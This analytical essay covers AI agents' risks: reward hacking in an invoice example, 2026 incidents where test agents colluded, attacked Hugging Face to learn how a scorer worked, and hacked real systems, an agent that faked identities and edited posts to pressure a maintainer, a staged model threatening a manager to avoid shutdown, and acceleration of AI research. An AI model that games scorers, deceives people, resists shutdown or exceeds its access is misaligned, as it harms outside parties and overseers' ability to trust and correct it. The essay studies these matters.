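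The gap becomes a problem when an agent is goal-directed. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that score well, even when they do so by reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. A model that has often gained from reward hacking in training may keep looking for chances to do it once deployed.

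Long plans also create intermediate aims. A second login, more running time or access to someone else's files would help with many goals, so an agent may seek them whatever its task. Bostrom's extreme example is a machine that turns the Earth into computing hardware. A more familiar example is a coding agent that searches for an administrator's password because a test won't run without it. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces such overreach to goal maximisation, because the best way to reach a goal can involve breaking the limits that people set.

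None of this does damage until the agent can act. An agent that only drafts changes may propose overwriting an order, but a person would have to make the change.

The last link, correction, depends less on the agent than on the people around it. The clerk may spot an overwritten order the same day, an auditor may find it a year later, or nobody may ever look. Businesses can tolerate late correction because most of their losses are recoverable, but a loss of control would be irreversible. The earlier links are the same for an invoice agent and a superintelligence, so work on them can help with both.

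### When the best-scoring plan is the wrong one

Suppose 30 of the 412 March invoices don't match at first. Of these, 22 have an innocent explanation, such as a late delivery record. The other eight are overcharges of £720 each, or £5,760 in total. The firm scores the agent by the share of invoices it ends up marking as matched.

| Plan | Invoices matched | Score | What the firm gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
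| Match the easy ones and leave the rest | 382 | 92.7% | 30 cases for a clerk to sort out |
| Investigate all 30 and resolve the 22 | 404 | 98.1% | A list of eight overcharges to reclaim |
| Change the orders to agree with the invoices | 412 | 100% | False records and a loss of £5,760 |

The firm wants the second plan, but its own measure ranks the third one higher.

Let P be the set of plans that the agent can find and carry out, S(p) the score of a plan p, and V(p) its value to the firm. An agent that maximises its score picks the plan in P with the highest S. Making the agent more capable adds plans to P, so the highest available S never falls, but the V of the chosen plan can. Moving from the first plan to the second raises both S and V, but moving to the third raises S and lowers V. A manager who watched only the score would see an improvement at both steps.

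If the firm subtracted points for edited orders, the best-scoring plan might be to mark the eight overcharges as agreed price rises. The firm could add a second model that reads the agent's log and rejects anything suspicious, but then a plan that includes a clean-looking log scores higher than one with an accurate log. Each repair rules out a plan that somebody thought of, and the agent then chooses the highest-scoring plan that remains.

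Real agents are not perfect maximisers. Developers also train them to be honest and follow instructions, and most current models would probably choose the second plan. The example shows which plan maximising favours, but not how often real agents would choose it.

### Bad at the task, or good at the wrong task

An agent can fail by doing its task badly, as when it reads £4,080 as £4,800, or by doing the wrong task well, as when it rewrites eight orders without error. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish agency from mistakes and bugs. Both failures leave a wrong number in the accounts, so the finance manager may not be able to tell them apart, but a better model fixes only the misreading.

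Greater capability reduces the first kind of failure almost by definition, and the rise in the success rate of OpenAI's agents during 2026 is mostly progress of this kind. But greater capability can make the second kind worse, because a stronger agent finds plans that a weaker one would miss and makes fewer mistakes that would expose them. Firms also tend to give wider permissions to agents that rarely make mistakes. That is sensible if the worry is mistakes, but a firm can learn little from a low error rate about what the agent would do if a forbidden plan scored better.

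Greater capability doesn't have to make things worse, because a stronger model is also better at working out what the clerk meant, including what the clerk never wrote down. A weak agent might change the orders without knowing that this is forbidden. A strong one will usually know, so its behaviour depends on whether its training makes it act on that knowledge. In July 2026, hundreds of agents recognised a limit and crossed it anyway.

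### The incidents of 2026

Agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all took unauthorised action against real organisations or people that year. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account of OpenAI's case. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The details of the other two cases come from the organisations' own accounts, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

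| Who ran the test | When | Scale | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 8–13 July | About 1,200 agents in contact, about 700 of them in the attack | Agents reached private databases and code at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | From April | 6 of 141,006 runs | Agents broke into three organisations and took login details and data |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI found no real-world harm |

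OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The investigators report an estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets could not be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days.

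Within hours, agents on this message board had worked out the secret strings without completing the task. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any string obtained that way, so hundreds of them tried to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out how the scorer worked. But according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not checking the agents' records, and they could have got full marks by handing in the strings.

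The investigation suggests that the attack had a good deal to do with the agents' score, although Amodei wrote that it had nothing to do with their task. The investigators had AI agents sort the reasoning that 100 participants who joined in the busiest hour had written out as they worked. The reasoning showed an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and a wish to help other agents in 21. These numbers are rough, because the investigators had little time to check them and the model that did the sorting, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident.

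Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and did not take part. A scan of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

The case also shows that a correction may leave the cause of a failure in place. On 4 July, an earlier group of agents had caused an outage in the same internal system. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. Although OpenAI had removed a channel, the new agents had the same reasons to look for one.

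In Anthropic's incidents, the company's prompt incorrectly described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open, so Claude reached real targets instead of the fictional ones it was supposed to break into. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

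AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

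AISI's numbers imply that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, included an unauthorised action, while Anthropic found six such runs in 141,006. Neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI's challenge was hard and sometimes set up incorrectly, and its runs were not independent, because later agents picked up accounts and materials left behind by an earlier one. Many of the tests in Anthropic's total may have given agents little reason to go online. AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

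### Was Hugging Face most of a takeover attempt?

Paul Christiano thinks the properties of agents that cause failures now could also cause loss of control. In his lectures he argued that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover would, though he isn't claiming that it nearly became one, according to Christiano and Wiblin. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says this and similar events caused "very small-scale harms", but such harms might become irreversible with very powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years.

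Much of the comparison is accurate. The agents couldn't succeed honestly, so they looked for ways to cheat, worked together, took access they hadn't been given and tampered with records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues can't confirm the takeover of the evaluation computers, because the period OpenAI set for their inquiry ended on 13 July. They did find that agents had gained administrator rights over one internal OpenAI system by then.

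Christiano accepts that the agents neither treated people as obstacles nor aimed at full control, and the investigation found other signs of restraint. One agent suggested to the others that it email a researcher to ask for access to data. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted this and waited.

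Agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, which seems to conflict with Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running. But many volunteers had little running time left, or believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so continuing would have done little for their scores. Some passed their notes to agents with more time. The behaviour may show concern for the group, or that survival matters to such agents only while it helps their scores. The second possibility is less comforting, because survival would be more useful in a longer task with more at stake.

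The lack of hostility towards people is weaker reassurance than it seems, because no person was blocking the agents. They thought an automated scorer stood between them and a pass, and they tampered with it. When a person was in the way in AISI's test, the agent tried to deceive that person. One of Christiano's two missing elements has therefore appeared, though on a small scale and in a different model, and AISI can't say how far the agent believed the situation was real. Wang and colleagues also describe a staged test in which a model threatened to expose a manager's personal secrets to prevent its own shutdown. None of the three cases includes the other element, an attempt to gain lasting control over people, or shows how likely such an attempt is.

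Others see ordinary security failures. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. Willison (2026) writes that AISI accidentally attacked other companies during a test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that some experts suspect OpenAI of botching its test environment. All of them can point to human errors: impossible tasks, an open connection and a lack of live monitoring. Anthropic thinks a clear list of the systems in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

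This reading is largely right about what to do next, but it only partly explains what happened. The errors explain why the agents were able to attack outsiders, but not why they tried to. AISI found that its agents overstepped even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Workplaces also have plenty of impossible requests and logins that grant too much access, so an agent that behaves well only in a perfectly configured setting is not much use to them. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that the AI was in some sense doing what OpenAI had told it to do, and that this was still a misaligned AI going rogue.

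On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators calls the attack a major warning shot. A reader replies that the explanation may be simpler: the system tries very hard to finish its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator become useful ways to do it. The reader means this to make the attack less alarming, but Christiano worries about the same mechanism, and his concern doesn't depend on the agents having a secret ambition. Describing the systems as agents doesn't excuse the companies either. Chan and colleagues compare the developer to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm.

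There are better reasons to be cautious about the extrapolation. Agents in the tests were told to hack, with safeguards off, and about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. An agent that processes invoices has no such instructions and usually runs on a less persistent model. The cases are therefore more alarming for AI developers, who run experimental models on their own systems, than for the average firm.

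Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three to stop once it saw that its target was real, which is also evidence against any simple rule that more capable agents behave worse. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison, and admits that the model went further than it should have. Still, stopping required both being able to recognise a real system and being disposed to care that it was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, but used its reasoning to explain the suspicion away. If new models reliably stop when a forbidden plan is the only way to pass, the case for extrapolating from July 2026 will be much weaker.

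### AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes intervening much earlier, by building highly capable AI that has no goals in the world. This "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would produce theories that could explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both would express uncertainty instead of committing to a single answer. If the clerk asked whether a supplier had really raised its price, the system might reply that this was 85% likely. It would not email the supplier or edit the order, and it would have no goal that either answer could advance.

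In Chan and colleagues' terms, the proposal from Bengio's group keeps the intelligence and removes most of the goal-directedness and directness of impact. Aguirre's Tool AI has a similar purpose, but its design is less detailed. The group wants such a system to help scientists with research, including on AI safety.

One objection to using predictors instead of agents is that buyers want agents. A firm with 412 invoices wants them dealt with, and a probability for each one would leave most of the work undone. In 2023, Chan and colleagues were already pointing to strong economic and military incentives to build more agentic systems, and the growth in agent use since then supports them. A developer responding to these incentives could easily turn the predictor back into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queried it for the action most likely to get the invoices matched, then carried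 out that action. The system would again have a goal and the problems that follow from having one.

Prediction can also be harmful. Chan and colleagues note that a system trained to predict what users will like can sometimes score better by changing what they like. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues want training that never rewards the system for the effects of its answers.

The proposal also includes using Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents, which partly answers the commercial objection. Before the invoice agent changed an order, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the change would cause harm, and block the change if that chance was above a set limit. The firm could keep its agent, and a supplier could sell the guardrail as an extra.

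This is the most practical part of the proposal, but it gives the agent another test to pass. An agent that searches hard for plans will tend to find harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as the Hugging Face agents spent days on a scorer that existed only in their own reasoning. A guardrail with no goals of its own would have no reason to collude with the agent, but it would need to be about as good at foreseeing harm as the agent is at planning. Developers currently have much stronger commercial reasons to improve the agent than the guardrail.

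## How deploying agents can speed up the development of superintelligence

AI developers have strong commercial reasons to improve their agents, and each paying customer strengthens those reasons. Customers' payments also fund computing power, and developers learn from customers' use where models fail. AI companies also use their own agents to help build the next model. If all this brings superintelligence closer, a firm that uses an agent to reconcile its invoices contributes to the outcome that Amodei and Christiano fear, but probably very little, because the best evidence of acceleration comes from agents used inside the AI companies.

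### Revenue and computing power

Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train models, test new ideas and serve users. Revenue pays for some of these chips and attracts investment to pay for more. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic's share listing, planned for November 2026, could be the largest ever.

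The blogger Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it grew at a rate that would make it eight times larger over a full year. Combined revenue can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. For example, if OpenAI grows 3.5-fold every year and Anthropic tenfold, their joint revenue grows about 4.2-fold when Anthropic earns a tenth of it and about 6.8-fold when Anthropic earns half.

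These growth rates are rough. An eightfold annual rate over four or five months means that revenue grew by a factor of 2 to 2.4, and a few large contracts could change that figure substantially. Todd's estimates also predate the public prospectus for Anthropic's listing, which is a better source because it has to include audited accounts. Even audited revenue would not show how much money a company has left for research after paying to serve its customers.

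Revenue probably did more to sustain the earlier pace of progress than to cause the recent acceleration. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Revenue could still have contributed by paying for the chips Anthropic needs to run experiments and the agents its researchers use.

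### Feedback and training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks and a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and users can provide both. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug supplies a task. The program's tests, or the programmer's decision to keep the change, show whether the agent succeeded. The agent's developer can then train on the session. If the developer notices that agents often fail at a certain kind of job, it can also have its staff write practice tasks of that kind, without putting any customer's data into the training set.

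Developers have plenty of data on how people use their agents. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but the analysis did not measure how much this use improves later models. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it, though it excluded business customers' data. It is therefore plausible that data from deployed agents improves later models, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

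Deploying agents probably speeds up AI development more in some uses than in others. A model learns little from its ten-thousandth supplier invoice, and skill at matching invoices doesn't help much in designing a better model. Coding skill helps more, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code. Claude Code's users also spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so a software company's bug reports may well improve the next model more than an accounts department's corrections.

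### Agents in AI research

Agents can also do the research themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as in earlier years. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic reported these figures itself, without an audit, the same month it filed to go public.

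The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data, staff numbers and records of AI use. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

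The public part of METR's case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR measured how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, and the ratio between the two rates depends heavily on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
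| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |

The first three rows come from Bot Mutiny's summary and the last from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out the choice of which models to compare. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

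METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that figure highly uncertain. If Anthropic's speed has doubled, then on the simplest reading AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without it. If the true acceleration were only 1.3-fold, AI would account for about 0.24 of the extra 0.3. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

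METR gives other reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. AECI measures tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress at work that needs judgement. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rise look bigger. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if AI is about to take over more of the research. Readers can't weigh all of this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

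The conclusion is more credible because it surprised the people who reached it. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence makes some acceleration likely and AI a probable cause, but it does much less to establish whether the speed-up is 1.4 or 2 times.

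### Why a twelvefold gain can become a doubling

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than METR found. In informal emoji polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited research showing that people judge such effects badly. Even an accurate poll would only measure how much faster staff work, and the company's overall progress may not speed up by the same amount.

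Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 55 days of the work 12 times faster, cutting it to 4.6 days. The other 45 days are spent on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next. The project now takes 49.6 days, about half as long as before.

If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the overall speedup is 1/((1−f) + f/s). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With f = 0.55 and s = 12, it gives 2.02. This is an illustration, not METR's calculation, and it uses 55% because that value makes the two numbers fit together. The table shows the overall speedup for other values.

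| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 12 times faster | 24 times faster | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 7.3 | 10.0 |

In this model, a company gains little by making AI faster at work it already speeds up, and much more by giving it other parts of the job. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but they also saw "signs of life". If agents become able to choose and run experiments well, the company would move to the lower rows of the table, where the gains are much larger.

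In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons backwards from the doubling. Capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through methods that use it more efficiently. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, all of the acceleration must come from better methods. If methods used to account for half of the progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If they accounted for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

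Researchers also need chips to test their methods. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold improvement then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to very roughly ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. AI would therefore have to help Anthropic as much as giving every researcher ten days of time for each calendar day.

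Her tenfold figure is close to the employees' twelvefold, but this is only weak confirmation, because she assumed the equal weights for simplicity and people may misjudge their own speed by a wide margin. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely. The question also matters for forecasts, because in the 100-day example the speed-up can't exceed 2.2 until AI takes on more kinds of work. Cotra's model has no such limit, so further gains in labour would keep speeding up research, though less than proportionally.

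### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubling could be a one-time increase, or it could start recursive self-improvement that keeps getting faster. The outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining research problems get harder.

Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build. If each generation makes the next arrive in four-fifths of the time, even after allowing for harder problems, the gaps shrink to 4.8 months, then 3.8. Any number of generations would fit into 30 months, unless a physical limit stopped the gaps from shrinking. If the problems get harder as fast as AI improves, the gap stays at six months. If they get harder faster than AI improves, the gap grows, even though each model is better than the last.

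Cotra argues that the doubled pace is a sign of growing help from AI. Human staff numbers are still rising at about the old rate and discoveries are getting harder, so AI has to contribute more each month to keep research moving at twice its old speed. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation would fail if the early gains came from work that was unusually easy to automate.

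METR found no shortage of computing power, data or new methods that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The most useful evidence would be the pace of progress over the next few generations of AI, both on benchmarks and on tasks that need judgement. A steady rate of about twice the old one would be consistent with a one-time increase, though on Cotra's account even sustaining that rate would take more and more help from AI. If the rate climbed to three and then four times the old one without faster growth in staff or chips, it would be hard to explain unless AI was speeding up its own development.

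It also matters whether agents speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. If they did, each generation of models would arrive sooner but would not necessarily get less safety work, though experiments that need months of real use would still fall behind. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two kinds of research, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

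### Models at work before release

Outsiders who follow public launches see this process late. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, unreleased models drove the acceleration. Anthropic finished training one in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October. These models make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that it did.

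Suppose a law requires an outside safety test 30 days before any public launch, as Hassabis has proposed for US developers. A company finishes a model in July and gives it to its researchers, who use it to build another by September and a third by October. If the company launches only the third, the law first applies after two earlier models have already influenced it. If the company launches none of them, the law never applies. Such a law works well for an agent that might mislead customers, because they can't use the agent before its launch, but it is poorly suited to loss of control, which could begin inside the company.

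Internal use can also cause present harms. Bot Mutiny relays a report by Axios that Claude bypassed a paywall in Georgia to get vote-count data during a statistics project inside Anthropic, though nobody had asked it to. Anthropic said Claude did not access voter registration systems or individual records. The incident was minor, but a rule that applied only to products would not have covered it or the attack on Hugging Face.

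California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are not made public, and a summary can mislead. According to KSL, METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration at the time. That report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised a fuller analysis by the company "in the coming weeks".

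A law regulating internal use could apply from the day a model becomes available to most of the developer's employees. Brinsa notes that METR's assessment recorded this date for each model at Anthropic. The law could also apply from the day an agent first gains permission to change training code. Either trigger could answer the objection that regulation of internal use has no clear starting point because researchers try out half-finished models all the time. Developers could try to avoid the first trigger by giving a model to a few teams at a time, so a law would probably need both.

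### Forces in the other direction

Deployment can also slow research, because chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power. It could use all of them for research each year, or use half to serve customers and expand its total by 60% a year with the revenue. If it serves customers, it has 50 units for research in the first year, 80 in the second, 128 in the third and about 205 in the fourth. It does more research each year from the third year onwards than it would have done without customers, but its cumulative research doesn't pull ahead until the fourth year, when it reaches 463 units compared with 400.

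The numbers are invented, and in practice investors pay for chips long before customers do. Still, the example shows why the time frame affects whether deploying agents speeds up or delays superintelligence. If superintelligence is ten years away, revenue from agents probably brings it closer. If Cotra's naive extrapolation is right and it could arrive within a year, a developer that moved chips from research to customers might delay it. Howard's proposal to reserve a laboratory's best model for outside users relies on the same trade-off.

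Slow adoption by other organisations also limits the effect. A hospital that spends three years deciding whether to use an agent gives the agent's developer no revenue or feedback during that time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such delays across most of the economy, although programmers have adopted agents faster. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects showing coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and Anthropic's study of Claude Code.

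A firm that refused to buy an invoice-processing agent out of caution would do very little to slow AI research, because AI developers start using their own models immediately. The developer would lose one small fee, and the agents in its laboratories would keep working. Customers who want to influence the pace of research would do better to ask their supplier how it uses its unreleased models.

### When an institution can no longer do without its agents

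Deploying agents could lead to a loss of control even if it doesn't speed up research. In the first month, a firm can switch off the agent that processes its invoices and lose only a few days of a clerk's time. Three years later, the clerks have left, suppliers send invoices in a format meant for agents, and nobody remembers how to handle exceptions. The firm may still have the right to turn the agent off, but it could then no longer pay its suppliers on time.

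Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a much larger version of this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. These losses can reinforce each other, for instance when companies that depend on AI use their wealth to influence the laws on AI. People could permanently lose most of their influence even if no AI rebels and each decision to use one seems reasonable.

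Machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries while ordinary people gained political power, which a critic could cite against the argument. Kulveit and his colleagues reply, with good reason, that those workers moved into jobs where employers still needed them. AI that could do nearly all jobs would leave workers no such jobs to move into. The argument therefore depends on how many kinds of work AI can do, and it is much weaker if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will still need to supervise AI.

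Another objection is that well-aligned AI would help people notice their declining influence and act on it, but competition could keep them from acting. A firm might agree with an honest agent's advice to keep its clerks as a precaution, but still drop them because its rivals had done so. Governments can solve such problems by imposing the same duty on everyone, as they do when they make banks hold reserves. The argument is therefore most worrying where governments already depend on the systems they would have to restrain.

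In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) goes further and tries to show that the process becomes irreversible. He argues that institutions spend their effort on visible crises and lose the experts who plan for slower dangers. They then hand more decisions to AI because human judgement looks slow and expensive, which weakens that judgement further. In his simulations, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions.

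Those dates follow from equations that Sahoo chose for a hypothetical world after human-level AI, so they are not forecasts. His claim that rational institutions won't pay to keep human skills is also too strong. Airlines make pilots practise flying by hand, and hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail. They do so because they have seen automation fail, or because a regulator insists. An institution whose agents have never failed badly has less reason to pay for practice, and it may find out how much it depends on them only when it tries to stop using them.

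The invoice firm could have two people reconcile a sample of invoices by hand each month. This would catch errors that the agent missed and maintain the skill the firm would need if it switched the agent off. A national government could do the same for its tax and benefit systems, at greater cost. Otherwise, it could find it very hard to support a slowdown in AI development that required withdrawing the agents running those systems.

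## Where the two concerns compete: attention, delay and openness

Checking some invoices by hand serves both concerns, but other measures require trade-offs. A parliamentary committee that spends its time on the risk of extinction has less time to address fraud. Delaying superintelligence gives safety researchers more time but may also delay cures. Restricting access to a powerful model helps protect it from theft but also keeps out independent researchers who might find its faults.

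### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Critics were calling concern about superintelligence a distraction before ChatGPT was released. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In 2023 the editors of *Nature* made the same criticism. They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

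If warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, people who read them should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

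The table shows the main effects of reading about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this, and a value below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
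| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harms. Only one of the six results for immediate harms suggests that the headlines distracted people from them. In Study 2, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower (p = 0.051). Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt this result than the fact that it narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold. Study 3 was larger, aimed to replicate the earlier results, and found a slightly positive effect. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study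 2. Half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a high rating, whereas a committee that holds ten hearings a year has to divide them between the two.

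The same limit applies to *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they occurred. The paper concludes that governments should balance their efforts across all kinds of risk. Doing so may reassure people, but it isn't necessarily the best use of money, which depends on how much each risk would fall per pound spent. The researchers surveyed may also be unusual, since only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part.

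### Does it distract legislatures and regulators?

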